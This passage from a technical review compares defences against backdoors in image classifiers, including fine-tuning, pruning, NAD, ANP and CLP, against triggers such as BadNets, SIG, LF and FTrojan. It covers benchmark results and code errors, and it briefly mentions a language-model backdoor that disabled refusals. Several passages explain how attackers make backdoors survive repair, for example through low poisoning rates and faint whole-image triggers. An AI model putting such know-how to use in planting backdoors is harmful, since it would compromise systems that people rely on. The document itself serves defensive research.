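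Fine-pruning's one apparent success, on MobileNetV3, is also doubtful. The ASR fell to 0.60%, so the trigger rarely produced the attacker's label, but the repaired network still classified only 13.33% of triggered images correctly, compared with 82.22% of clean ones. After NAD, the same network classified 57.00% of triggered images correctly, so the LF pattern alone does not make the images unrecognisable. ANP did much better on PreAct-ResNet18, where the repaired network classified 82.72% of triggered images correctly.

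The Neural Cleanse results complicate the argument about strength. On PreAct-ResNet18, the method reduced LF to 1.41% and lowered clean accuracy by only 1.57 points. Evidently a small change to the network is enough if it is in the right direction, and a reconstructed trigger provides that direction. But the method first has to find something resembling the trigger. In this table, it missed LF on MobileNetV3 and Blended on PreAct-ResNet18. Sha and colleagues, using the same benchmark code and type of network, found instead that Neural Cleanse dealt with Blended on CIFAR-10 but did not detect LF. Wu and colleagues ran it with five random seeds and found that its detection step was very unstable. Super-fine-tuning avoids this problem because it has no detection step.

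### Stripes of a single frequency

SIG is a purer frequency trigger than LF because it is a single sine wave. It was also one of the six attacks in the papers that introduced NAD and ANP, and both methods did well on average. ANP's average ASR across the six attacks was 1.2%, so its ASR on SIG was at most about 7%. By 2021 there was already evidence that repair could remove a backdoor with a single-frequency trigger.

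The benchmark's results for SIG are more mixed. The table gives the ASR in per cent from the same experiments as the LF results.

| Network | No repair | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | NAD | ANP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreAct-ResNet18 | 98.27 | 2.37 | 26.20 | 10.66 | 0.01 |
| VGG19 | 99.80 | 98.16 | 99.93 | 99.18 | Not tested |
| DenseNet-161 | 98.67 | 19.30 | 27.57 | 18.47 | 2.64 |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 99.71 | 3.98 | 0.12 | 3.63 | 99.71 |
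| MobileNetV3-Large | 98.70 | 2.51 | 0.00 | 1.87 | 78.30 |

Plain fine-tuning removed SIG from three of the five networks but never removed LF. How the benchmark plants SIG probably explains much of this. SIG leaves every label correct and adds stripes only to images that already belong to the target class, which here is aeroplanes. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images of aeroplanes, and a poisoning rate of 10% means 5,000 altered images, so every aeroplane in the training set has stripes.

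The accuracy figures support this. The unrepaired PreAct-ResNet18 with SIG had a clean accuracy of 84.48%, almost nine-tenths of the 93.90% that a network without a backdoor reached. It had apparently learned nine classes properly but could hardly recognise an ordinary aeroplane. Fine-tuning on clean images therefore had a large error to correct in the class that the backdoor used, and accuracy rose to 90.80%. If an attacker put stripes on only half the aeroplanes, fine-tuning would have much less to correct.

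Even so, a large error does not guarantee that the network forgets the trigger. Fine-tuning raised VGG19's accuracy from 81.69% to 86.89%, so the network evidently learned to recognise plain aeroplanes, but it still classified images with the stripes as aeroplanes 98.16% of the time.

The supplement also has one of the few tests of whether a trigger's frequency affects repair. Wu and colleagues varied the number of cycles in the SIG stripes from one to five and repaired each PreAct-ResNet18 with ANP, which removes more neurons at a higher pruning threshold.

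| Cycles across the image | ASR before repair (%) | ASR after ANP, threshold 0.2 (%) | ASR after ANP, threshold 0.6 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.31 | 10.97 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 83.22 | 19.07 | 4.63 |
| 3 | 90.11 | 25.48 | 1.12 |
| 4 | 97.16 | 9.59 | 1.01 |
| 5 | 97.18 | 1.73 | 0.82 |

They conclude that higher frequencies make SIG both stronger and harder to defend against. The figures support the first claim but, for ANP, not the second, since at the lower threshold the stripes with five cycles were the easiest to remove and those with three were the hardest. More forceful pruning at the higher threshold again worked on every version of the trigger, bringing all five below 5%, but clean accuracy fell by between four and eight points. An image 32 pixels wide can hold waves of up to 16 cycles, so the test covers only the lower third of the range.

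### From smooth triggers to faint ones

Among frequency triggers, forceful repair works best on LF and SIG, neither of which is typical of the triggers previously reported to survive repair. The benchmark's SIG stripes have a strength of 40, twice that of the original traffic-sign trigger. This gives a peak signal-to-noise ratio of about 19 decibels, compared with 41 for the much fainter FTrojan. LF isn't necessarily faint either, because, as Wu and colleagues point out, its design limits the trigger to low frequencies but does not limit how much it changes the image.

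LF also affects networks differently from other attacks. Wu and colleagues mapped how much each frequency contributed to a backdoored network's prediction on a triggered image. Most of the backdoored networks relied on high frequencies, while the LF network relied more on low ones. They show only one randomly chosen image per case, so the result is only illustrative, but it is a reason not to treat LF as representative of frequency triggers in general.

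It is difficult to predict whether a backdoor with a faint high-frequency trigger would be harder to remove. The network has to amplify a tiny signal through many layers, and large, rough changes to the weights could easily disrupt that. But ordinary CIFAR-10 networks are also sensitive to high frequencies, so fine-tuning on clean images might preserve or rebuild the filters that detect the trigger. Fine-tuning would then have to break the link between those filters and the target class.

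The reported failure to remove FTrojan does not show that stronger fine-tuning would also fail. Wang and colleagues used the default settings of NAD, whose developers started the learning rate at 0.1 and used 5% of the training data. Sha and colleagues found that a peak learning rate of 0.1 also failed to remove Blended and LF, even with twice as much clean data. Their results suggest that a trigger covering the whole image would survive NAD's default settings whatever its frequency, as FTrojan did. They removed Blended and LF by raising the peak to 0.3, and Wang and colleagues did not try anything comparable on FTrojan.

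Sha and colleagues also tested super-fine-tuning only on attacks with a poisoning rate of 10%. In the benchmark, Wu and colleagues found that for several attacks the ASR after fine-tuning first rose with the poisoning rate and then dropped sharply at the highest rates, a trend that held in repeated runs with different seeds. An attacker who poisons 1% or 5% of the data may therefore leave a backdoor that is harder to remove. FTrojan worked almost every time with 5% of the data poisoned, and Hammoud and Ghanem's trigger did so with 1%.

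A direct test would take little time. The 2024 version of the benchmark includes code for FTrojan among its 20 attacks, and 0.089 GPU hours is a little over five minutes. Someone could plant FTrojan at several poisoning rates and run super-fine-tuning against it at peaks of 0.1 and 0.3, with a BadNets network and a Blended network for comparison.

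## Whether the backdoor sits in a few neurons or is spread through the network

Pruning can remove a backdoor without much damage only if some neurons carry the backdoor and do little else. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (Dunnett, Arablouei et al., 2025) describes this as the premise of pruning defences in general. The designers of FTrojan and similar attacks doubt that this premise holds for their triggers, because a faint change to the whole image might leave only a faint trace across the whole network.

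### Twelve channels instead of one

Suppose that twelve channels feed into the class scores, each with an outgoing weight of 4 to the target class, "aeroplane". All twelve are active on clean images, because the network also uses them to recognise objects. The trigger raises the output of each by 0.25, so together they add

12 × 0.25 × 4 = 12

points to the aeroplane score. The single dormant channel described earlier added the same amount by rising from 0 to 3.

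A defender who ranks channels by their activity on clean images will prune the dormant channel early but rank the twelve active channels among those worth keeping. If the defender prunes six of them anyway, the trigger still adds 6 points, which multiplies the odds of "aeroplane" by about 400. That would change the label of an image whose aeroplane score was 4 points behind the leading class, but not one that was 8 points behind. The attack success rate (ASR) would therefore tend to fall gradually, and each removal would also remove something the network needs for clean images.

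A backdoor can be hard to locate even if it occupies a small part of the network. Twelve channels, for example, are only about 2% of the 512 in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18. A defender with only clean images would struggle to find them, but someone who had the trigger could check which channels change when it appears.

### Measuring how each channel responds

Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, introduced a measure called trigger-activated change (TAC). They run each test image through the network with and without the trigger, and average the difference in a channel's output:

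TAC = (1/N) Σ ‖F(xᵢ) − F(xᵢ′)‖

Here F(xᵢ) is the channel's map for the i-th of N clean images, and xᵢ′ is the same image with the trigger. The Euclidean norm ‖·‖ is never negative, so increases on some images can't cancel decreases on others. If each channel's output is a single number, the dormant channel has a TAC of 3 and each of the twelve active channels has a TAC of 0.25. Computing TAC requires the trigger, which researchers have but defenders don't.

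Zheng and colleagues measured TAC in a ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor, trained on CIFAR-10. In some layers, a few channels had far higher values than the rest, which is direct evidence that a patch backdoor can be concentrated in a few channels.

However, a high TAC doesn't prove that a channel matters to the attack. A channel that rises by 2 but has an outgoing weight of 0.1 adds only 0.2 points to the aeroplane score. Each of the twelve channels rises by only 0.25, so its TAC is one-eighth as large, but it adds a full point.

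In *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, Li, Jiang and Yi (2024) instead removed individual filters, each of which produces one channel, and measured how much the loss rose on clean images with their correct labels and on triggered images with the attacker's label. In ResNet-18 networks with six kinds of backdoor, including BadNets and Blended, they found "hybrid" filters whose removal raised both losses. Backdoors with frequency-domain triggers are therefore not the only ones that share channels with ordinary recognition.

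Removing one filter at a time can miss a backdoor that several channels share, because each channel looks unimportant on its own. Suppose a triggered image's aeroplane score is 7 points above the highest other class score, and would be 5 points below it without the trigger. If the backdoor relies on the dormant channel, removing that channel raises the loss for the attacker's label by about 5. If it relies equally on the twelve active channels, removing the trigger's effect on one of them cuts the lead to 6 points and raises the loss by less than 0.002.

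### Spread over pixels and spread over neurons

A trigger can cover the whole image and still activate only one channel. Suppose that a trigger brightens and darkens alternate pixels of a 32 by 32 image by one grey level, like a faint chessboard. A channel could multiply the pixels by +1 and −1 in the same pattern and add up the results, so that the trigger contributes 1,024. If the ordinary content of an image varies independently by about 10 levels per pixel, its total typically varies by only

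10 × √1,024 = 320

because positive and negative amounts mostly cancel. The trigger is a tenth of the ordinary variation at any one pixel but more than three times the variation in the total. A convolutional network would compute this in stages, with small filters first and sums over larger areas later, but it could still end with one channel that detects the trigger.

A patch trigger can activate many channels. A white square, for example, has a bright interior, horizontal and vertical edges, and corners, and a network may have several channels that respond to each of these features.

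Zheng and colleagues' pruning results are evidence that a trigger covering the whole image can depend on a small share of the channels. Their method, channel Lipschitzness pruning (CLP), looks for channels whose output could change a lot when the image changes slightly. It estimates this sensitivity from the weights alone, so it needs neither the trigger nor any clean images. On CIFAR-10 it removes every channel whose estimated sensitivity is more than three standard deviations above the average for its layer.

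| Trigger | Clean accuracy before (%) | Clean accuracy after (%) | ASR before (%) | ASR after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 93.86 | 93.46 | 100.00 | 1.38 |
| Blended | 94.17 | 94.07 | 99.62 | 1.90 |
| WaNet | 94.50 | 94.06 | 99.67 | 0.56 |

Blended and WaNet alter most of the image, but CLP removed both backdoors with little loss of accuracy. It pruned only channels that scored at least three standard deviations above their layer's average, and at most a tenth of the channels in a layer can score that high. Removing that small a share was enough to stop the backdoors working in these networks. The remaining channels may also have responded to the trigger, but they could not sustain the attack on their own.

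The result is less reliable than these figures suggest. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, used CLP with the same threshold on their own CIFAR-10 networks. It left an ASR of 33.10% for BadNets and 30.46% for Blended. For WaNet, clean accuracy fell to 10.23% and the ASR was 100%, which suggests that the pruned network assigned almost everything to the target class. CLP's results therefore depend on how the network was trained. But BadNets and Blended gave similar results here too, so there is still no sign that the Blended backdoor, which has the larger trigger, was more widely spread through the network.

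Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined twelve attacks in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* and found that even those with hard-to-see triggers left prominent backdoor neurons. They suggest that a network may need a stronger internal response to a faint trigger because the trigger changes the image so little. Hammoud and Ghanem give the opposite explanation, that a small change to the image leads to small changes throughout the weights.

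### Reconstructing the change without the trigger

Iwahana and colleagues tried to estimate TAC from clean images alone. They worked with the features, the values from which the last layer computes its class scores. For each class k, they looked for the smallest single shift s that would make the network assign every clean image to that class:

minimise ½‖s‖², with (wₖ − wⱼ) · (zᵢ + s) ≥ 0

Here zᵢ is the feature vector of image i, and wₖ and wⱼ are the last layer's weights for classes k and j. The condition must hold for every image i and every class j other than k. Backdoor training should make the target class unusually easy to reach, so the defender looks for a class with an unusually small shift. In the backdoored CIFAR-10 networks, the target class's shift was at least 2.35 standard deviations below the average for the ten classes, compared with 1.48 for the smallest shift in a network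 without a backdoor.

The reconstructed shift correlated strongly with the true TAC. A defender can use it for pruning, by removing the channels with the largest shifts, or for fine-tuning, by training the network to give the correct labels even after the shift. Iwahana and colleagues tried both. With a pruning ratio of 20%, pruning alone left these attack success rates:

| Trigger | Part of the image it changes | ASR on CIFAR-10 (%) | ASR on German traffic signs (%) |
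|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Patch | 37.74 | 0.30 |
| Trojan | Small stamp | 69.89 | 45.74 |
| Input-Aware | Local pattern | 0.32 | 31.11 |
| Blended | Whole image | 43.56 | 56.08 |
| WaNet | Whole image | 36.99 | 69.98 |
| LIRA | Whole image | 87.60 | 6.49 |

If spreading a trigger over the image also spread the backdoor over the neurons, pruning should have worked better on the first three triggers than on the other three. On average it did, leaving an ASR of 36% for the first group and 56% for the second on CIFAR-10, and 26% and 44% on traffic signs. But the results vary so much within each group that three triggers per group are weak evidence. On traffic signs, LIRA, a learned trigger that is hard to see, was easier to remove than the small Trojan stamp, and on CIFAR-10, BadNets and WaNet had almost the same ASR after pruning. Errors in the reconstruction may account for some of the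 variation. Also, none of the six attacks defines its trigger by frequency.

Fine-tuning with the reconstructed shift left an average attack success rate of 2.43% on CIFAR-10, compared with 46.02% for pruning. This may be partly because fine-tuning can adjust a channel that serves both the backdoor and normal classification without losing its normal function.

When Iwahana and colleagues followed the pruning with ordinary fine-tuning on clean images, some of the backdoors came back. For BadNets, the ASR rose from 37.74% after pruning to 100.00% on CIFAR-10, and from 0.30% to 98.81% on traffic signs. Most likely, the earlier layers still detected the trigger, and fine-tuning reconnected them to the target class. A backdoor can therefore be concentrated in one layer but also involve others, so counting channels in the last layer does not fully locate it.

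Dunnett and colleagues allow for such overlap in their pruning method. It learns one mask that should remove the backdoor and an inverse mask that should remove normal recognition, but both leave most of the network in place. Without these shared parts, the masks would have to split the network into two separate working networks, because every signal must pass through every layer.

### Clues in the weights and activations

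Concentrated backdoors can also affect the size of the weights. Weight decay shrinks weights that do little to reduce the loss, so large filters tend to be useful. Li, Jiang and Yi found that most backdoor filters had larger weights than clean filters of equal importance to clean accuracy, presumably because the backdoor filters also served the backdoor. But they also report that some more advanced attacks, including LIRA, may produce backdoor filters with small weights, which are hard to distinguish from filters that do nothing useful.

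Two other pruning methods, EP and BNP, remove neurons with unusual activation distributions. Suppose that a channel's value before normalisation has a standard deviation of 1 on clean images, and that 10% of the images carry the trigger. If the trigger adds 10 to the value, the standard deviation over all images more than triples. If it adds 0.25, as in each of the twelve channels, the standard deviation rises only to about 1.003. Such a method should therefore find a dedicated channel easily but miss a backdoor made of small changes. In their benchmark, Wu and colleagues found that the success of EP and BNP varied considerably between attacks. They suggest that the activation distributions depend on both the trigger and the poisoning rate.

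The number of neurons pruned is a rough upper limit on how many a defender has to remove, because a better ranking of the neurons might require removing fewer. When Wu and Wang tested adversarial neuron pruning (ANP), the ASR became low after they removed slightly more than 5% of the neurons, or about 240 of the 4,810 in a ResNet-18. A simpler pruning method needed a similar number, but accuracy began to fall significantly when more were pruned because the backdoor neurons were mixed with useful ones.

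### What the measurements cover for frequency triggers

Wu and colleagues' benchmark includes a tool for computing TAC and code for BadNets, LF, SIG and FTrojan, but their main analysis does not report TAC values for LF. A researcher could train a network with each attack, rank its channels by TAC and prune them in that order. If the LF or FTrojan backdoor is spread over more channels than a patch-trigger backdoor, the ASR should fall more slowly as channels are removed.

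The benchmark measures how specialised neurons are with the backdoor activation ratio. Wu and colleagues gave each network equal numbers of clean and triggered images, and listed the images that activated each neuron most. The ratio for a layer is the largest share of triggered images in any one neuron's list. A ratio near 1 means that at least one neuron responds mainly to the trigger, but it doesn't show how many do. Wu and colleagues report the ratio for five attacks, including BadNets and Blended but not LF.

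Their indirect evidence is hard to interpret. They suggest that BadNets creates a path of strongly activated neurons, which would explain why the loss on triggered images rises sharply when the weights change. *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (2026) describes a similar pattern in networks that detect computer intrusions, and uses it to find and remove backdoors. The loss was much flatter for LF, which might suggest that its backdoor has no such path. However, the loss was also flat for TrojanNN, which uses a small local trigger, so a flat loss does not show that a backdoor is diffuse.

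ANP removed 328 neurons from a network backdoored with SIG at a 5% poisoning rate, and 466 at 10%. The backdoor may have involved more neurons at the higher rate, or more neurons may have become sensitive enough for ANP to select. These counts do not compare SIG with a patch trigger. Because the count changed with the poisoning rate, a fair comparison between triggers has to use the same rate. Attack papers often use different ones.

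### Learning a frequency pattern

Rao, Wang and Liu (2024) argue in *Rethinking CNN's Generalization to Backdoor Attack from Frequency Domain* that a trigger changes an image's frequencies in a consistent way, and the network learns to associate that change with the attacker's label. Poisoned images come from many classes, so their ordinary content does not predict the label.

Networks trained on only the high frequencies of images memorised clean training images but classified new ones poorly, though they quickly learned to recognise triggers. Networks trained on only the low frequencies could learn visible triggers such as BadNets but had difficulty with WaNet and SSBA, which change low frequencies very little.

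Rao and colleagues then used fixed random noise as the trigger. A strength of 0.06 was enough for a high attack success rate at high frequencies, but at low frequencies the attack was less successful even at a strength of 0.8. They attribute the difference to the strong link between low frequencies and an image's original label.

The triggers may differ less in overall size than in strength, which differed thirteenfold. In a related experiment, Rao and colleagues defined the low band as the lowest third of indices in each direction and the high band as the highest two-thirds. If they did the same here, the high band had four times as many coefficients, and the norm of the total change was about seven times as large at low frequencies as at high ones.

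These experiments help explain why a network can learn a high-frequency trigger that people barely notice, but they don't show where in the network the backdoor sits. Rao and colleagues report no neuron-level measurements in their main experiments, apart from a pruning test of their own attack.

The claim that frequency triggers produce more diffuse backdoors than patches is therefore still a hypothesis. The simplest argument for it is that a trigger spread over many pixels must also be spread over many neurons. Zheng and colleagues' results for Blended and WaNet are evidence against this, while the averages from Iwahana and colleagues' pruning weakly support it. But none of these triggers is defined by frequency, and the network may detect all of them differently from FTrojan.

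How an attacker plants a backdoor may also affect where it sits. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) describes an attack that leaves every label correct and tests it on spiking networks, which communicate through discrete pulses. Pruning until clean accuracy had dropped by four points lowered the ASR by at most 28 percentage points, with a standard error of 27. The paper's explanation is that the attacker alters only the data, not the weights, so the network has to learn the trigger with neurons it already uses. This can't be a general rule, because Gu and colleagues also planted their backdoors by altering data and found neurons that fired only for the sticker.

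How widely a backdoor is spread may also depend on the attacker's goal. In pruning tests on language models, *ToxScreen* (2026) reports that a backdoor that stopped a model from refusing requests disappeared before the model's general abilities did, as expected of a concentrated backdoor. A backdoor that changed the sentiment of the model's answers was at least as widely distributed as those abilities.

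## How far learning rate, clean data and code decide the result

A backdoor may survive a repair because of its trigger or because of how the repair was run. Attackers who report that a backdoor survived usually credit the trigger. Sha and colleagues blame fine-tuning that is too gentle, and a programming error can produce the same failure. A single experiment that ends with a high attack success rate (ASR) isn't enough to tell which of these is the cause.

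The BadNets patch, a small white square, is a useful check because nobody argues that it is especially hard to remove. If fine-tuning fails to remove it, the likely cause is the training or repair procedure. TARE, Xu and colleagues' audit of how researchers score backdoor repairs, documents many such failures.

### The same patch in three sets of code

They planted the patch in CIFAR-10 networks with three sets of code: their own and two public toolkits, BackdoorBox and Wu and colleagues' BackdoorBench. They counted a backdoor as removed if the attack success rate (ASR) after repair was at most 5%. The table shows how many networks fine-tuning and neural attention distillation (NAD) cleared.

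| Code | Attacker's training | Cleared by fine-tuning | Cleared by NAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| BackdoorBench | 100 epochs, learning rate 0.01 | 11 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
| Their own | 40 epochs, learning rate 0.1 | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| BackdoorBox | 100 epochs, learning rate 0.1 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Fine-tuning ran for 100 epochs at a learning rate of 0.01 on 5% of the training data, both in BackdoorBench and in their own code. The average attack success rate (ASR) afterwards was 1.5% in BackdoorBench and 36.9% in their own code. BackdoorBox fine-tunes for ten epochs on 10% of the data, and this didn't remove the backdoor from any network at the default learning rate of 0.001 or at 0.01.

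To find the cause, Xu and colleagues rebuilt the attack in their own code with BackdoorBench's training recipe. Fine-tuning then left an average ASR of 2.0% and NAD left 2.4%, so their repair code could remove the patch backdoor. When they used the benchmark's learning rate but kept their own 40 epochs, fine-tuning removed the backdoor from one of three networks and NAD from none, so the attacker's learning rate does not fully explain the result. The full recipe also produced a slightly weaker backdoor, with an ASR of 90% before repair instead of 94% to 95%. Because they trained only three networks per recipe, they could not tell which difference mattered.

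The attacker's learning-rate schedule also affects how hard the backdoor is to remove. BackdoorBench normally lowers the rate almost to zero during training, and under that schedule fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD removed the BadNets backdoor in all 33 runs. When the rate stayed at 0.01 throughout, the same defences removed it in only 15 of 33.

One possible reason is that training at a constant 0.01 leaves a network with weights that withstand steps of that size, so a repair at 0.01 hardly changes it. If training ended with tiny steps, the final weights were never exposed to steps that large, and the same repair may change them more. This is a guess, but it would also fit the poor results on networks that the attacker had trained at 0.1. Whatever the reason, an attacker who controls training can easily change the learning rate schedule, and a defender who receives only the weights won't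 know which schedule was used.

### The defender's learning rate

The defender's learning rate has an even clearer effect. Xu and colleagues took 14 networks backdoored with the patch and fine-tuned them for ten epochs on 5% of the training data, using their own code.

| Learning rate | Networks cleared | Average ASR after repair (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 of 14 | 85.6 |
| 0.02 | 1 of 14 | 61.3 |
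| 0.05 | 14 of 14 | 1.8 |

Testing only a learning rate of 0.02 would suggest that the white square survives fine-tuning, whereas testing only 0.05 would suggest that fine-tuning always removes it. Sha and colleagues found a similar change for harder triggers when they raised their peak rate from 0.1 to 0.3. However, the rate of 0.05 also lowered clean accuracy by an average of 4.28 percentage points on the eight networks for which the audit reports this loss.

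These numbers don't give a safe learning rate for other networks. A rate of 0.01 failed on all 14 networks here but worked on all 11 in BackdoorBench, where it ran for 100 epochs on networks with a different training history. Also in BackdoorBench, five epochs at the much lower rate of 0.0001 cleared none of 20 networks with BadNets or WaNet backdoors.

### NAD depends on its teacher

NAD uses separate learning rates for its teacher and student. Xu and colleagues first fine-tuned the teacher at 0.01, and NAD removed the backdoor from none of the 14 networks. Fine-tuning at 0.01 had left the backdoor in place, so the student was imitating a backdoored teacher.

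They then fine-tuned the teacher at a learning rate of 0.05, which removes the patch backdoor, and NAD cleared 13 of the 14 networks. The remaining network had an ASR of 13.8%. The student still trained at only 0.01, a rate at which plain fine-tuning for the same number of epochs never worked. So imitating a clean teacher did remove the backdoor, even though both copies saw only clean images. NAD lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points, whereas keeping the teacher fine-tuned at 0.05 would have lowered it by about four.

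A researcher can therefore reach almost any verdict on NAD by choosing the learning rate. In *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2022) searched over several learning rates for NAD. This makes the comparison fairer to NAD, but a real defender, who can measure only clean accuracy, would tend to choose lower rates that leave the backdoor in place.

### More clean data, or more training

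In the same audit, Xu and colleagues tested how the amount of clean data affects the result. They repaired ten networks backdoored with the patch, again for ten epochs, using different shares of the training set. They compared fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.02 with a version of fine-pruning that removes the least active 30% of channels in most layers.

| Clean images | Share of training set | Cleared by fine-tuning | Cleared by fine-pruning |
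|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1% | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| 2,500 | 5% | 1 of 10 | 9 of 9 |
| 5,000 | 10% | 1 of 10 | 9 of 9 |
| 10,000 | 20% | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 50,000 | 100% | 10 of 10 | 9 of 9 |

(Where the total is nine, one run didn't finish.)

Fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.02 needed far more data than a defender usually has. However, the number of epochs was fixed, so a defender with 50,000 images also took 100 times as many training steps as one with 500. The experiment by Sha and colleagues on smaller clean sets also doesn't separate the effect of more data from the effect of more steps. Doing so would require holding the number of steps constant.

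Fine-pruning was much less sensitive to the amount of data, but it depended on which layers the defender pruned. When Xu and colleagues pruned only the last convolutional layer, as Liu and colleagues originally did, they cleared the backdoor from none of their 88 runs, even after removing up to 95% of the layer's channels. The term fine-pruning is used whichever layers are pruned, so a paper that reports a backdoor surviving it without naming the layers omits a detail that can reverse the result.

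### The attacker's poisoning rate

The success of fine-tuning also depends on how much of the training data the attacker altered. Min and colleagues found that it mostly fails at poisoning rates below 10%, and linked this to triggered images no longer forming their own cluster. Huang and colleagues also saw triggered images form a separate cluster when the network was trained with labels, both for BadNets and for an attack that leaves every label correct. When the network was trained on the same images without labels, the triggered images stayed near others of their true class.

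Using their own code, Xu and colleagues also found that repair worked less often at a 1% poisoning rate than at 10%. At 1%, only the heaviest fine-pruning they tried, which removed 40% of the channels, repaired all three networks. A low poisoning rate can therefore help an attacker by leaving fewer altered images to notice and making the backdoor harder to remove.

If the poisoning rate is too low, the network never learns the backdoor properly. In BackdoorBench, with 1% of the data poisoned, neither BadNets nor LF reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 90% on any of five networks, while Blended reached it on all five. Planting the backdoor can also fail at higher poisoning rates. At 10%, three of eleven WaNet networks had an ASR of only 37% to 75% before any repair, although their clean accuracy looked normal. Researchers who train one network per attack could easily mistake such a failure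 for a successful repair.

Feature shift tuning (FST) works better than plain fine-tuning at low poisoning rates, but attackers have adapted to such methods. Wang, Li and Wong (2026), in *DSA*, describe an attack that uses a different trigger for each image and places triggered images where clean ones are rare. They say this placement keeps the attack success rate (ASR) high after fine-tuning defences, including FST.

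### Errors that look like findings

Xu and colleagues also list the mistakes they found in their own programs. Most are easy to make, and several would have changed a published conclusion.

The most serious error was that their program used the same random numbers to choose the attacker's and the defender's images, so both got the same set. The defender was therefore fine-tuning on the correctly labelled originals of the pictures the attacker had altered, which made repair look too easy. With independent sets, the number of successful runs in their main comparison fell from 47 of 48 to 37 of 48. For fine-pruning in the last convolutional layer, it fell from 18 of 32 to none.

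Their fine-pruning code had further faults. It set the chosen channels' weights to zero once and then fine-tuned the whole network, so the weights gradually became nonzero again and the "pruned" network ended up as an ordinary fine-tuned one. The code now resets those weights to zero after every step. The version for the last layer also pruned a convolution that one of the network's shortcuts bypasses, so most of the signal went around it.

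Batch normalisation caused another fault. Zeroing a channel's filter makes the convolution's output zero for every image, but batch normalisation then adds its learned shift, so the channel still outputs a constant. Xu and colleagues measured an average output of 0.331 on channels they had meant to silence. To silence a channel, a defender has to set the learned scale and shift to zero too. A constant output is the same whether or not a trigger is present, so this fault alone would not preserve a backdoor. But it changes the inputs to every later layer, which can reduce accuracy for reasons unrelated to the backdoor.

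Their version of Neural Cleanse had a different problem. It searched for a trigger in rescaled pixel values only up to 1.0, but the white of the BadNets patch was 2.06 on that scale, so the search could never reconstruct the actual square. After they corrected this and another setting, the detector flagged all 14 backdoored networks instead of nine. In a paper about a new trigger, the same error could have been mistaken for evidence that the trigger evades Neural Cleanse.

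### Accuracy lost on a network with nothing to remove

Learning rate and pruning both involve a trade-off with clean accuracy, so a defender needs to know how much removing the backdoor lowers accuracy. Researchers usually measure this as the drop in accuracy after repair, but that drop also includes whatever damage the repair would do to any network, backdoored or not.

To measure that damage, Xu and colleagues trained the never-poisoned twins described earlier, which share a backdoored network's recipe and random seed, and applied the same repair to each twin and its backdoored counterpart. The table gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points, for BadNets in BackdoorBench.

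| Repair | Backdoored network | Never-poisoned twin |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.01 | 0.13 |
| NAD | 2.10 | 0.33 |
| Fine-pruning | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| ANP | 6.50 | 2.49 |

Fine-pruning made the backdoored network slightly more accurate, so it appears to do no harm, but it lowered the accuracy of the backdoor-free twin by about a point. Averaged over seven repair methods, accuracy fell by 2.34 points in the backdoored networks and 1.98 in the twins. Most of the accuracy loss that researchers attribute to removing a backdoor can therefore occur in a network that has none.

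The difference between the two columns does not accurately measure the accuracy lost to removal either, because the backdoored networks started 2.06 points below their twins, and a network that starts lower has more to gain from further training. Xu and colleagues tried to correct for this with clean networks that they deliberately made less accurate, either by training on some wrong labels or by training on fewer images. The two methods produced corrections of opposite sign, so they left the figures uncorrected.

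Whether fine-tuning raises or lowers accuracy can depend on how well the network was trained beforehand. BackdoorBench's settings for WaNet and two other attacks stop training at epoch 100, just before the first scheduled drop in learning rate. This leaves the networks under-trained, and fine-tuning then supplies some of the training they missed. It raised the accuracy of the WaNet networks' never-poisoned counterparts by 1.99 points. After Xu and colleagues corrected the schedule, the same fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 0.51 points.

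Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how much a repair has changed a network, because an under-trained network can gain accuracy even when its weights change a great deal. This weakens the earlier comparison of LF across five BackdoorBench networks, where those that lost more accuracy also seemed to have larger falls in ASR.

### Holding the settings fixed and changing the trigger

The trigger also affects the result. Xu and colleagues repeated the BackdoorBench experiment with the same repair settings but used Blended instead of the white square. Fine-tuning, NAD and fine-pruning had each cleared all 11 BadNets networks, but none of them cleared any of the eight Blended networks. Fine-pruning came much closer than the other two, with an average ASR of 13.0%, compared with 67.6% after NAD and 87.5% after fine-tuning.

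They then added LF, FTrojan and Refool, which overlays a faint reflection like one in a window. Each of the four attacks poisoned 10% of the data. Fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD together succeeded in one of 69 runs against these attacks. Fifteen of those runs were against FTrojan, so the defences stopped it at most once.

This is better evidence than the attackers' own tests, because a group with no new trigger to promote used the same code for every attack and trained at least five networks for each. At BackdoorBench's settings, FTrojan and LF resist repair far more than a patch does, but so do Blended and Refool, whose designers did not define them by frequency. The results fit the idea that triggers covering the whole image are harder to remove, but they don't show that frequency matters beyond that.

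In the same networks, adversarial neuron pruning (ANP), which prunes channels that cause errors when slightly disturbed, removed the backdoor from all five networks with FTrojan, all five with LF, all five with Refool and six of the eight with Blended. Pruning can therefore work even when the trigger is faint and spread over the whole image.

This comparison favoured ANP because BackdoorBench chooses ANP's pruning threshold by measuring the ASR on triggered test images, which a real defender doesn't have. Xu and colleagues therefore reanalysed the saved results with a rule that uses only clean accuracy. It prunes as much as possible while accuracy stays within 10% of its original value, or about nine points. ANP still cleared every FTrojan and LF network. The never-poisoned twins of the FTrojan networks lost 1.43 points of accuracy under the benchmark's rule and 5.78 under the new one. A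 defender who only suspects a backdoor would have to accept a loss of the larger size. A stricter accuracy limit could also leave backdoors in place. When Xu and colleagues ran ANP in their own code and allowed a loss of only two points, it cleared just three of 14 networks with the white square.

### FTrojan and NAD again

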